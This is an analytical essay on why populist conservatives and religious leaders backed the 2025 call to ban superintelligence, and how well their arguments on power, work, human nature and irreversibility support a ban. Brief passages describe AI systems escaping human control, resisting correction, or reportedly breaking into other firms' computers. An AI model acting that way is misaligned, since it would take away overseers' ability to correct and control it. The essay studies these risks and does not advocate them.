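The order was weaker than the moratorium would have been. It did not repeal any state law. The task force would have to win its cases in court, and only Congress could pass the law that Sacks and Kratsios were to propose. Before Trump signed the order, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that "the power to preempt rests firmly with Congress". Gregg Keller, a Republican strategist, thought the president had a strong legal case because AI is plainly interstate commerce. Keller may be right that it is, but the constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, so his point supports a federal law more than an executive order.

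Hawley and DeSantis criticized Trump's order. DeSantis had just proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida, which would stop state and local agencies from using Chinese AI tools and prohibit the use of a person's name or likeness without consent. The order put the proposal in doubt before the state legislature was due to meet in January 2026.

Bannon blamed the president's advisers, which let him oppose Trump's policy without breaking with Trump. He told the *New York Times* that Sacks and his allies were "leading the White House down the road to perdition". In a January interview with Mitchell (2026) for *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, he called the dispute "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" and described the White House technology office as "basically captive" to technology billionaires.

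Allen told Mitchell that his reasons for defending state laws went beyond states' rights. He wanted to use the states "as much as possible to impede these companies' advancement", as well as to protect children and vulnerable adults. Blackburn, who had opposed the moratorium in the summer, was meanwhile promoting a single federal rulebook of her own, so she had evidently not objected to federal rules as such. She said that Trump had asked her to introduce it, and that it would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

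A few days after AmFest, the December conference of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, Bannon spoke to Jon Stokes, who wrote *Silicon Rebellion*. Bannon had been loud in a bitter dispute over Israel at the conference, but he dismissed it to Stokes as "high school cafeteria". He called AI "the central issue of our time" and expected it to dominate the 2026 elections. "We are summoning the demon," he added, a phrase that Musk had used about AI in 2014.

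### What explains the shift?

Bannon, at least, was hostile to technology companies before he opposed superintelligence. He was denouncing their leaders in early 2021, before ChatGPT was released and well before his quarrel with Musk over visas. He also had a personal grievance, since Spotify and other platforms had removed his podcast. The pandemic seems to have fed this hostility. In *The MAGA Case Against AI Accelerationism*, Allen discussed with Wright (2025) how the pandemic had sparked a backlash against technology among Trump's supporters, and Bannon's 2021 programmes fit that account. But people who distrust technology companies usually ask for other things, such as breaking them up or limiting their control over speech. Bannon's hostility is a better explanation of why he would not trust these companies with superintelligence than of why he thought superintelligence mattered.

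Bannon's views on AI did not originate in his feud with Musk, though Salon suggested that AI might be just another front in it. He took up the subject of transhumanism almost four years before their dispute over visas. Allen was already criticising Musk's plans in April 2023, when he admitted that Musk had "captured the hearts of the right". The feud also can't explain Beck's opposition, since Beck cited Musk as a witness to the danger. A broader rivalry with the tech right fits Bannon's behaviour better. He made AI central to his programme in the year when, as The Star noted, people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the administration. His targets also grew to include Altman, Amodei and Sacks. This rivalry could explain the timing and ferocity of his campaign, though he already held the underlying view.

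The role of fear for jobs is less clear. Allen was raising it in 2023, and by January 2026 Bannon, who had political reasons to stress it, was blaming it for Trump's falling support among young voters. Niquette and Cook found signs of a backlash against AI in the November 2025 elections, but these had more to do with data centres and electricity bills than with unemployment. People worried about jobs also have good reason to restrict AI long before it becomes superintelligent, so although the argument could bring listeners to Bannon's side, it does not lead naturally to the specific ban he endorsed.

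The best evidence of sincere belief in the danger comes from Beck, who was presenting the idea of uncontrollable AI in 2012, when it offered him no obvious political advantage, and returned to it for years. The evidence for Bannon is mixed. He signed beside Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser, and opposed a policy that mattered to the president, both of which put him at some disadvantage. He also told Stokes that the world could not reverse course once it had gone down this path. Yet on 6 November he had called AI developers "completely and totally incompetent" outside a narrow field, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that they are about to build the most powerful technology in history. Stokes, who runs an AI company and doubts that superintelligence is possible, thinks that the populists' deepest objections are spiritual, and that they raise water, electricity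 and jobs mainly to weaken the billionaires. If he is right, Bannon's conviction is real but comes more from religion than from any forecast about AI.

The preemption fight came between Bannon's older complaints and his signature, and it may have pushed him towards a ban. But the Future of Life Institute published the Statement only in October, so nobody can tell whether he would have signed a similar text in 2024. The fight was not enough on its own to produce support for a ban, since Greene, Hawley, Davis and DeSantis all joined it without supporting one.

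The populists mixed these motives. In September 2026 Allen, who had left his post at *War Room*, debated the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale before a conservative audience in Dallas. According to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*, he called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". He was apparently referring to AI systems that had got into other firms' computers. His remarks combined the populists' long-standing complaint about foreign labour with AI safety advocates' fear of losing control of AI.

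## What arguments did the populist right make, and do they lead to a ban?

The populist right made four main arguments against advanced AI in 2025, about power, work, human nature, and the danger of an irreversible disaster, including human extinction. Only the last leads directly to a ban on superintelligence. The arguments about power and work apply just as well to AI already on sale, and people who accept them may prefer antitrust action, limits on automation or redistribution.

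| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A few companies hold great power over citizens who never agreed to it, and AI will give them more | Citizens must stop these companies from ruling through AI |
| Work | People need to earn a living to be independent and support a family, and AI will replace most workers | Society must keep work for people |
| Human nature | Human limits are part of human dignity, and the builders of superintelligence want to escape them | Anyone who values human dignity should oppose the project |
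| Irreversibility or extinction | Nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people, and a failure could be permanent or kill everyone | Nobody should build one |

### Power

Hawley made the argument about power in his speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He said the technology industry's products of recent decades had transferred power in one direction, "from us to them". His examples were phones that addict children, platforms that record every click and algorithms that sell people's attention. He warned that if nobody directed the development of AI, the "tech barons" would become even more powerful in a country whose people are supposed to rule themselves as equals.

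Hawley's argument depends much more on who owns AI than on how capable it is. A few companies could gain more control over the economy with systems far less capable than superintelligence, so a senator who accepted his premises would have reason to act long before anyone was close to building it.

Bannon's own remedy was antitrust law. "As MAGA, we are neo-Brandeisians," he told Becker in *Steve Bannon* on 3 October 2025, less than three weeks before the Statement came out. Louis Brandeis was a Supreme Court justice who opposed large concentrations of business power. Bannon blamed the Obama administration for letting technology companies become monopolies, and he wanted the government to break them up. Breaking them up would not prevent superintelligence, because one of the smaller companies could still build it, and more competitors might make the race faster. A ban on superintelligence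 would also not address his complaint about monopolies, since it would leave Google as large as it is now.

He was still making the argument a year later, telling a Washington assembly in September 2026 that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). But he wanted to cut China off from American chips and AI technology before turning to regulation at home. Bernie Sanders, not Bannon, used the event to promote a bill banning superintelligence. Bannon preferred that Trump act by executive order because legislation would "take a while" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). That preference is awkward for someone who complains of rule without consent, since a president can issue an order without a vote in Congress and the next president can cancel it.

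The power argument does lead to a ban if we add the premise that superintelligence would give its owners a lead no court or election could undo, because antitrust action would then come too late. Someone could still accept all of this and want the government to build superintelligence instead. Hawley's own bill lists nationalisation as an option.

### Work

Hawley based his argument about work on the claim that a man who cannot find work, and so cannot provide for a family, is not free. He expected AI to replace many workers, including factory workers, bank staff, 3.5 million truckers, twice as many drivers for companies such as Uber and, on one chief executive's forecast, half of entry-level white-collar workers.

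In the speech excerpts that Senator Josh Hawley's office published, the only proposals concerned children, but the full speech proposed much more. "Most jobs should be reserved for humans," Hawley told the conference. He wanted only humans to drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He also wanted the government to inspect the most advanced AI systems, give people property rights in their data, and let them sue companies that used it.

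These limits on automation would apply to systems far less capable than superintelligence. Hawley would ban self-driving taxis, which the Statement's prohibition would not affect because they are nowhere near outperforming people at most cognitive tasks. His comparisons also suggest that he favours regulation, since he likened AI to aircraft, nuclear reactors and the internet, all of which the law permits but restricts. He took the same approach in 2026, when his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* quoted him promising to "bend the arc of this technology" towards families and labour.

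The forecast about white-collar jobs matches one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In TheBlaze, Jon Stokes pointed out that Amodei gains from making it, because investors who believe it have reason to think his company could one day earn what employers now spend on workers. That is a good reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Stokes thought AI was unlikely to take every job within three to five years, but said his own start-up had stopped hiring software developers below a very senior level.

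The work argument could lead to redistribution if people who lose their jobs lose only income, since the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone. Hawley's premises rule that out because he values the independence that comes from earning a living as well as the money. A voter who mainly fears poverty might accept the payment and let the technology go ahead.

### Human nature

Hawley opened his speech with the epic of Gilgamesh, a Mesopotamian king who searches for a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent and goes home "still mortal—but still human". He thought today's technology billionaires were on the same quest. He traced their ideas to Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who declared his belief in transhumanism in 1957. Huxley had written that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean that transhumanists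 want an elite to replace ordinary people and rule.

Rachel Bovard, in her speech to the same conference, defined transhumanism as the belief that technology can take human capacities "beyond current human limitations". She called it an existential threat to human dignity and compared it with the serpent's promise in Genesis that people would be as gods. *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia*, an article in The American Conservative, quotes her definition and argues that transhumanism is a fringe idea used mainly to give populists an enemy. It also objects that the word covers everything from the health regimes of eccentric millionaires to technological growth in general.

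The complaint about breadth is fair, and it matters for a ban. A drug that sharpened memory beyond the normal range would be transhumanist by Bovard's definition, while a superintelligence that left human bodies and minds alone might not be. To connect transhumanism to superintelligence, Hawley and Bannon relied on the motives of the people building AI. Bannon told Becker that technology leaders all focus on "eternal life" when one talks to them in person. That is hard to check, and a system built by people with no interest in living forever could be just as dangerous. Hawley tried to avoid the problem by arguing that AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". But the effects he had in mind were mostly a more powerful elite and workers without jobs, so his argument returns to power and work.

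Bannon had a more specific worry about enhancement, which he explained earlier in 2025 in The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*. He expected AI, gene editing, robotics, quantum computing and advanced chips to converge on an "enhanced" human being. He predicted that once a tenth of parents had enhanced their children, others would quickly follow, including religious parents who objected, because their own children would otherwise fall behind. This is a serious argument for a common rule, since no family could resist the pressure alone, and Bannon said it would take "some regulatory apparatus". But the rule would have to cover gene editing and brain implants, because a ban on superintelligence alone would not stop parents from genetically enhancing their children.

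Bovard shares many of these premises and still welcomes AI. She also distrusts the men who build it, and told Stokes she didn't want the investor Peter Thiel "at the head of my coalition". But when she warned conservatives against a "Luddite crouch", she also praised AI as the century's "defining problem-solving technology", according to TheBlaze. Bannon, by contrast, had told The Harvard Salient that he admired what the original Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machines, had tried to do.

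She judges AI by whether it helps people with their natural activities or replaces human knowledge, relationships or craft. She supports its use in healthcare, data analysis and transport, so she and Hawley would probably disagree about self-driving taxis. She is less concerned with superintelligence than with chatbots, which she fears could corrupt their users and even expose them to demonic influence. She also criticized reproductive technology. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* reported that she advised young men of the tech right who were intrigued by gene-edited babies to put away their phones and "talk to more girls".

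Bovard's test could support a ban, because a machine better than people at essentially every cognitive task would be the most complete substitute for them anyone could build. But she asked the conference to encourage AI's "appropriate development here at home". Her case shows that a conservative can regard transhumanism as evil, distrust Silicon Valley and still want the United States to lead in AI.

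### Irreversibility and extinction

Bannon told Stokes that "we are summoning the demon in a very primal way", repeating Musk's metaphor. Musk was a strange source for him, and Salon noted that some on the right also criticised Musk for his profile picture, which showed him in armour bearing an occult symbol. Bannon gave the metaphor a religious meaning, explaining that the Holy Spirit makes people in the likeness of God, and that "now this is man doing it".

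Bannon's image of a demon can support two different policies. If he means that superintelligence is literally demonic, no research could make it acceptable, and the ban should be permanent. If the demon stands for a power that its makers cannot control, a reliable method of control would remove the objection, and the conditional prohibition he signed would be enough. Bannon's talk of blasphemy favours the literal reading, but Stokes thought he was describing the same threat as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are both atheists, which suggests that the demon is a metaphor.

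His more useful claim, made to Stokes, was that "once you're down this path, it can't be reversed." A government can repeal a bad tax or break up a monopoly years after it forms, but it could not recall a system that had escaped human control. If that is right, rules that apply only after release would come too late, which is a reason to ban development itself, and this argument fits the Statement's text better than any of the others.

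Writing in TheBlaze, Stokes compared such warnings to the ghost stories boys tell around a campfire. But he wrote that nobody can know how close superintelligence is. That uncertainty is a poor reason to wait if a mistake would be permanent.

Bannon did not always hold to this argument. He complained to Becker that companies were pursuing AGI "with no controls at all", a complaint that good controls would resolve. In the same interview he called the AI boom a stock-market bubble as bad as the one in the 1990s. The two positions are compatible, because investors overpaid for internet companies in that decade and the internet still changed the world. But listeners who conclude that AI is mostly hype will see little need to ban its most powerful form.

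### Geoffrey Miller's talk

Miller combined all four arguments in his talk at the conference, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. He warned them that superintelligence would destroy five things they valued: human survival, education, jobs, marriage and faith. He published the full text in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*.

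He began with survival, putting the chance that superintelligence would soon doom humanity at well over 50%. He said that most AI safety experts put it at 20% or more, but people who already fear AI are more likely to specialise in its dangers, so those experts are not a neutral sample. He exaggerated when he claimed that almost everyone in AI understands that building superintelligence would be like playing Russian roulette with the whole species, because experts disagree widely about the risk.

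He then set extinction aside, saying that many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" by it and found it too speculative or distant. He spent the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived and the AI industry got the future it wanted.

This made Miller's case a dilemma. If developers lose control of superintelligence, everyone may die, and if they keep control, conservatives lose most of what they value. A listener who finds the first outcome far-fetched can still reach his conclusion through the second, so the argument was a sensible one for an audience with little interest in AI safety.

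The second half of the dilemma is weaker, because much of the harm Miller described has already begun or doesn't require superintelligence. So many students were cheating with chatbots that he had gone back to pencil-and-paper tests. He feared that AI tutors would teach children the "secular, globalist" values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and that AI girlfriends and boyfriends would become so attractive that no human partner could compete. A school can ban chatbots, a conservative company can train its own tutor, and a state can restrict companion apps. Miller himself advises Keeper, a start-up that uses AI to match people who want marriage and children, and he doesn't object to narrow systems of that kind. He could reply that schools can still return to paper tests today, whereas superintelligence would leave people no such alternative. But he would need to show that laws and customs could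 not restrain it.

On work, he compared AI to mass immigration. He said the Trump administration was defending the country's physical borders while ignoring an invasion across its "digital borders". Superintelligent systems would not assimilate, marry or share the nation's faith, he argued, and a few could copy themselves into billions. "But they will take our jobs," he added. The comparison let him start from a belief his audience already held strongly, instead of first teaching them about machine learning.

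The comparison with immigration does not fully support a ban. Immigration law mostly decides who may enter and how many, so the closest equivalent would be a licence or a quota for AI systems. Opponents of immigration can also welcome AI as a replacement for migrant labour. The American Conservative argued that robots picking fruit and AI programs writing code would free the country from its dependence on migrant workers.

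Miller had a better argument against the economists' usual claim that new technology creates new jobs to replace the old ones. AGI, as he defined it, can learn any job at least as well as a smart human, so it could learn the new jobs too, and more advanced systems would learn them faster than people could retrain. AI companies would then have to support everyone through taxes. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year and asked how many generations the companies would keep paying. Husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and each child would become, in economic terms, "a ward of the state". If he is right, permanent unemployment would start with AGI, so a law that banned superintelligence but allowed AGI would not prevent it.

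His last charge, that developers were replacing God with a "sand-god" made from silicon, was meant for an audience he took to be mostly Christian. It led straight to his demand to "shut down all ASI development, globally" through strict regulation and treaties, since he thought China had as much to lose as America. He also wanted a worldwide campaign to ostracise anyone trying to build superintelligence, whom he called traitors to the nation and apostates.

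Miller explained the hostility in a comment below the published text, after a reader objected that the talk demonised many AI safety researchers too. He wrote that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have". He believed that technical safety research often served to make AI companies look responsible while they continued their work. Stigma has some practical advantages over a law because it needs no vote in Congress, can cross borders and can discourage talented people from joining the companies. But it can't stop people who don't care what conservatives think of them, and Miller had just described most AI developers as liberal atheists who view traditional religion with contempt.

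### The technical argument

AI safety advocates can argue for the same ban without conservative premises. Developers train a modern AI system on a vast amount of text, which sets the weights of its neural network, rather than writing it line by line. Miller told his audience that the best systems have more than a trillion weights, and that reading them aloud would take about 130,000 years. Nobody can tell from the weights what the system will try to do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that after an intelligence explosion, such a system might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. They conclude that nobody should build one until someone knows how to give it safe goals, or to correct it when it resists.

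On this argument, a superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether a Christian patriot or a transhumanist built it, whatever their motives, and breaking up Google or taxing its profits would not help. The argument also gives little reason to restrict self-driving taxis or chatbots that do homework. It therefore closely fits a ban on superintelligence alone, but it doesn't address most of what Hawley and Bovard were worried about.

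The populist and technical arguments would differ most if researchers found a way to make a superintelligence obey its owners perfectly. The technical objection would largely disappear, but Hawley's fear of an all-powerful elite would grow, because the system would carry out any order its owners gave. Workers would be no safer, and the religious objection would stand. A scientific consensus on safety, the Statement's first condition for lifting the ban, would therefore satisfy many AI safety advocates but leave most of the populists' complaints unanswered. Those complaints would have to fall under the second condition, strong public buy-in.

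## Why did religious leaders join, and what did they argue?

The religious leaders who signed the 2025 Statement did so as individuals, not on behalf of their churches. They argued mainly from human dignity, the value of work and people's duty to keep control of what they make. Most of these arguments support strict rules for AI at least as well as they support a ban on superintelligence. Pope Leo XIV, who holds similar views, asked for strong laws and independent oversight in his 2026 encyclical on AI.

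Catholics and evangelicals at first took up the subject separately. In January 2025 the Vatican published a long note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*. In May a group of mostly American evangelicals addressed an open letter to President Trump, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute hosts on its website. In September experts meeting at the Vatican drafted an appeal to the pope, *Fraternity in the age of AI*. Jewish and Christian leaders signed a joint statement in Rome the day after the 2025 Statement came out. The Christian Daily article *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes much of it. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* followed in May 2026.

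| Document | Authors | Authority | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | Two Vatican departments | Official Catholic guidance, with Pope Francis's approval | Human control, accountability and careful use of AI |
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | Johnnie Moore, Samuel Rodriguez and about 30 others | The signatories' own | A council to advise on what AI should do |
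| *Fraternity in the age of AI*, September 2025 | A working group coordinated by Paolo Benanti | The group's own, though addressed to the pope | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public consent |
| Rome joint statement, October 2025 | Jewish and Christian leaders | The signatories' own | A "moral red line" against superintelligence until it is safe, controllable and wanted |
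| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV | One of the highest forms of papal teaching | Laws, independent oversight and sometimes a slower pace |

### The Vatican note

Two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, wrote *Antiqua et Nova* especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. Most of it is about AI already in use in hospitals, schools, workplaces and armies. It mentions superintelligence only as a hypothetical outcome that some people welcome and others fear.

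They warned that people's ability to control AI systems "may effectively diminish" as the systems learn more independently. They also thought researchers' fears for humanity's survival demanded "serious attention". But they raised those fears in a passage about autonomous weapons, and then called deliberate misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing".

The clearest ban they endorsed was one Pope Francis had already requested, on using weapons that choose and kill human targets by themselves. They also wanted "a clear stand" against every application of technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity. They didn't argue that superintelligence is such an application, though a Catholic could.

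### Moore's change of position

Johnnie Moore wrote the May letter with Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, who had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. They praised Trump as "the AI President" and told him that "Divine Providence" had made him the leader to guide the technology. They suggested a council of people whose main motive was not commercial to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

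The letter's signatories firmly objected to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also said of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win." They wanted the AI revolution to speed up "responsibly" and did not ask for any law against the machines they feared. They also did not explain what the United States should do if a rival began building one.

Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" in an interview for The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. He wanted America and its allies to innovate as fast as possible and "dominate this new age". He complained that "bad, paranoid policy" had halted nuclear power in the United States for thirty years, a view that made him an unlikely signatory to a prohibition with no end date.

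Five months later he did sign one. His supporting comment, as Hardin quotes it, opens by repeating word for word the May letter's sentence about useful tools and uncontrollable machines. He added only a second sentence, calling superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous.

With that sentence he widened his objection, which in May had been to machines that nobody could control. He had also moved from asking for advice to asking for a prohibition. In his comment he did not explain the change, and he did not withdraw his wish to win the race. The two positions are compatible if he meant a race for useful tools, but they conflict if he meant being first to the most powerful system anyone can build. Mark Beall drew a similar distinction for Congress in June.

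### The September appeal

Between the letter and the Statement, Benanti coordinated a text that anticipated the Statement's central demand. According to one drafter's account in *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), the group met online several times before gathering at the Vatican on 12 and 13 September, during a World Meeting on Human Fraternity organised by the Fratelli Tutti Foundation. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, by Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yuval Noah Harari as drafters.

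The drafters wanted governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The same words appear in the Statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October. The drafters also required "clear and broad public consent", which became "strong public buy-in" in the Statement. The match is too close to be an accident, and Bengio, Hinton, Harari and Benanti all signed the later text. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, spoke at the AI roundtable on 12 September and told Religion News Service (2025) that "we really need moral leadership on this issue". The wording could have come from either group, since the institute may already have been working on its own draft.

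The appeal was more ambitious than the Statement in other ways. Its drafters wanted a binding international treaty and an independent body with the power to enforce it. They also opposed legal personhood for AI and asked policymakers to protect people's right to live free of AI.

Benanti supplied no comment when the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement, so the appeal is the best available evidence of his reasons. It suggests that he supported a prohibition as part of a larger programme that included limits on monopolies, weapons and environmental damage. But a group wrote the appeal, so it does not show which parts mattered most to him.

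### Kim and the Rome statement

Walter Kim and Moore signed the joint statement in Rome on 23 October. The American Security Foundation hosted the summit. Other signatories included Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Rabbi David Bashevkin of the Jewish media organisation 18Forty, and Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, a Christian group concerned with faith and science.

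The signatories set out five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. They also declared that nobody should develop superintelligence before people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". This declaration closely resembles the 2025 Statement, but the signatories called it a moral red line and did not ask for a law. They also left out the Statement's condition of scientific consensus, and did not specify whose judgment of safety would count.

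Superintelligence was a small part of what the religious leaders cared about. Torjesen said she signed because of concerns about biased chatbots, facial recognition that helps governments persecute minorities, and AI in war. The National Association of Evangelicals, which Kim leads, summarised the text without mentioning superintelligence. It also called the text the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which is a separate 2020 document from Pope Francis's papacy that the signatories cited.

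Kim (2026) gave a similar summary in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, calling the five principles the "moral architecture of the AI age" and describing a second meeting, held in Athens in late May 2026, to apply them. He wrote that regulation "can be a guardrail, not a brake", but a prohibition on superintelligence is a brake on at least that one technology. He may have been thinking only of ordinary AI products, but in the article he seems to want ethical rules for a technology he expects to continue. In October he had also favoured using AI to relieve suffering and opposed a rush to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". The Statement goes further than anything else he has endorsed.

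### Does the encyclical ask for a ban?

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation on 25 May, according to *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026).

In his chapters on AI, work and war, Leo asks for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who accept their responsibility, but he does not ask for a ban on superintelligence or discuss it by name. He also defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times, which would restrain users of the technology more than its developers. He repeated his call for laws and oversight in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

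The pope's call to "disarm" AI is the passage most useful to supporters of a ban. By this he means ending the race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance, and he adds that "merely regulating it is insufficient". But he explains that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology", and the measures he describes are freeing it from monopolies and opening it to public debate, rather than stopping its development.

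When Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", he is discussing transhumanism and the human capacity for relationship and love. Out of context, the sentence could seem to reject superintelligence, which would by definition surpass people. Elsewhere he accepts that AI already often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, and he counts this as a benefit in many fields.

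Leo was willing to endorse other prohibitions. He called the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons "an important step" and rejected any use of AI to make lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions. The encyclical also prompted an assembly of Nobel laureates near Rome on AI and nuclear war. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist who attended, described its declaration during the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*. The participants wanted to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, which would also be a ban on a particular use of AI.

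Leo also sees the AI race differently from the evangelicals who wrote to Trump. They told the president that America had to win, while Leo objects to competition for dominance itself. A religious alliance against superintelligence could include both views for a while, but its members would disagree once asked whether the United States should stop before China did.

### The theological arguments

The Vatican and the Rome signatories base human dignity on the Genesis teaching that God made human beings in his own image. The Vatican concludes that a person's worth does not depend on ability, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has the same dignity as anyone else. Kim draws a political lesson from the same text. He writes that kings in the ancient Near East claimed to be the image of a god to justify their power, and that Genesis gave that status to everyone.

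This belief supports a ban only indirectly. If human worth does not depend on performance, a machine that outperforms everyone does not reduce it. The danger comes from people who do value others by their output. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest and bioethicist who spoke with Dumbacher, gave the examples of companies that use AI to select embryos for traits such as intelligence and strength, and of AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Superintelligence could make this habit worse by making most human work look useless, but the habit already does harm, and a ban would not end it.

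The argument about idolatry applies more directly to superintelligence. The Vatican warns against putting "an artifact of human making" in the place of God. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to, and that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity. In *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Perrigo applied the concern to AGI by asking what space a godlike machine would leave for God. He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, used to encourage colleagues to chant "feel the AGI".

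But idolatry depends on the worshipper's attitude. A lonely person could make an idol of a chatbot today, and an accountant could use a superintelligence without revering it. The idolatry argument requires a ban on development only if trying to build something godlike is itself a sin. Moore may have meant this when he called superintelligence immoral, but the Vatican's writers and the Rome signatories only told people not to worship AI.

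Leo opens his encyclical with the Tower of Babel, whose builders wanted to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. He describes their project as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", and he asks everyone to stop building another such tower. He contrasts it with Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section. For Leo, the choice is between these two ways of building, rather than whether to accept technology. His reading of Babel is therefore mainly an argument against a few companies deciding everyone's future without God or the public. It fits the Statement's demand for public buy-in better than its demand for proof of safety.

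Leo values work for reasons close to Josh Hawley's. He writes that people develop and contribute to society through work, and that financial help for the poor "cannot become the sole response" to their need. So he would not be satisfied if AI companies automated most jobs and supported everyone through the taxes they paid. But he is less restrictive than Hawley. He welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks. When employers automate, he wants them to protect jobs, retrain staff and give workers a say. He is also open to redistribution where work disappears. These measures would all apply to AI far less capable than superintelligence.

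The evangelicals made a cruder version of this argument in May, telling Trump that "virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary". They gave no examples, and the claim is too sweeping. In Genesis, Adam tends the garden before the fall, but God imposes exhausting toil afterwards as a punishment.

Stewardship, the belief that God has entrusted the earth to human care, gives believers reasons both to develop technology and to restrain it. The Vatican encourages science as a way of looking after creation, and Torjesen hopes that AI will help with environmental and health problems. But a steward must stay in charge. In a 2019 statement on AI, quoted in the Christian magazine Relevant, evangelical leaders wrote that this role was "entrusted solely to humanity by God". If so, people have no authority to give that role to a machine, even a benevolent one.

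Stewardship is the best theological basis for the conditional ban that Moore, Kim and Benanti endorsed. An AI system that escaped human control would end people's stewardship, while a program that reads X-rays doesn't threaten it. The argument would not justify a permanent ban on a superintelligence that people could reliably direct and switch off.

### Can a machine that does not think be a superintelligence?

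The Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI can perform tasks but lacks "the ability to think". It says human intelligence involves the whole person, including the body, emotions, relationships and a desire for truth, whereas engineers who call a machine intelligent are judging only what it produces. It adds that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature". If no machine is intelligent in the human sense, it may seem odd to worry that one will become more intelligent than people.

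The two views are consistent, because the 2025 Statement defines superintelligence by performance. A chess program can beat every human player without understanding what a game is. Similarly, a system might be better than any person at finding weaknesses in computer networks or designing a virus without understanding anything in the Vatican's sense. Leo's own description of AI makes such a system sound more alarming, since he denies that it has a moral conscience or can bear responsibility for consequences.

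The Vatican and AI safety advocates disagree about where a dangerous system's goals would come from. The Vatican states that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". If so, a disaster must begin with bad people or bad instructions, which helps to explain why the Vatican puts misuse first. The advocates think training can leave a system with goals that nobody chose. Pope Leo XIV moved some way towards their view in 2026, when he wrote that developers cultivate AI more than they build it, and that fundamental aspects of how it works remain unknown. He still denied that machines understand what they produce.

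Religious writers also use the word "tool" in two senses. The Vatican's writers call AI "a tool, not a person", which is a claim about what it is. The Rome signatories were concerned with control. They said that AI could serve humanity only "by remaining a tool", which implies that it might stop being one. A machine that nobody controls, such as a driverless lorry rolling down a hill, is not a tool in this second sense, even though it is not a person.

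The Vatican's view creates a problem for the wording of a ban. The Vatican says that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment, and it describes human thought as something that "eludes programming". If it is right that no machine will ever exercise moral judgment, and if moral judgment counts as a cognitive task, then no system could outperform people at every cognitive task. A law that defined superintelligence that way would never apply to anything. A Catholic who wants a ban would do better to define it by specific dangerous abilities, or by whether people can still control the system.

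### Signatures and church teaching

Benanti did not sign on the Vatican's behalf, and sources differ on his role there. Transformer and the Future of Life Institute called him the pope's AI adviser in October 2025. A month earlier, a LeggeZero account by someone who had worked beside him described him as a former adviser to Pope Francis, who had died in April. The best evidence of church teaching is Leo's encyclical, whatever Benanti's position under him. The September appeal had put the demand for a prohibition to Leo directly, but he did not take it up in his chapters on AI. That doesn't prove that he rejected it, because encyclicals usually leave detailed policy to governments, but Catholics who support a ban cannot say that the pope has asked for one.

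In the encyclical, Leo cites the US Catholic bishops only on work, for the point that a job is where young people form an identity, make friends and discover their vocation. This is a reason to worry about mass unemployment, but it gives no guidance on superintelligence.

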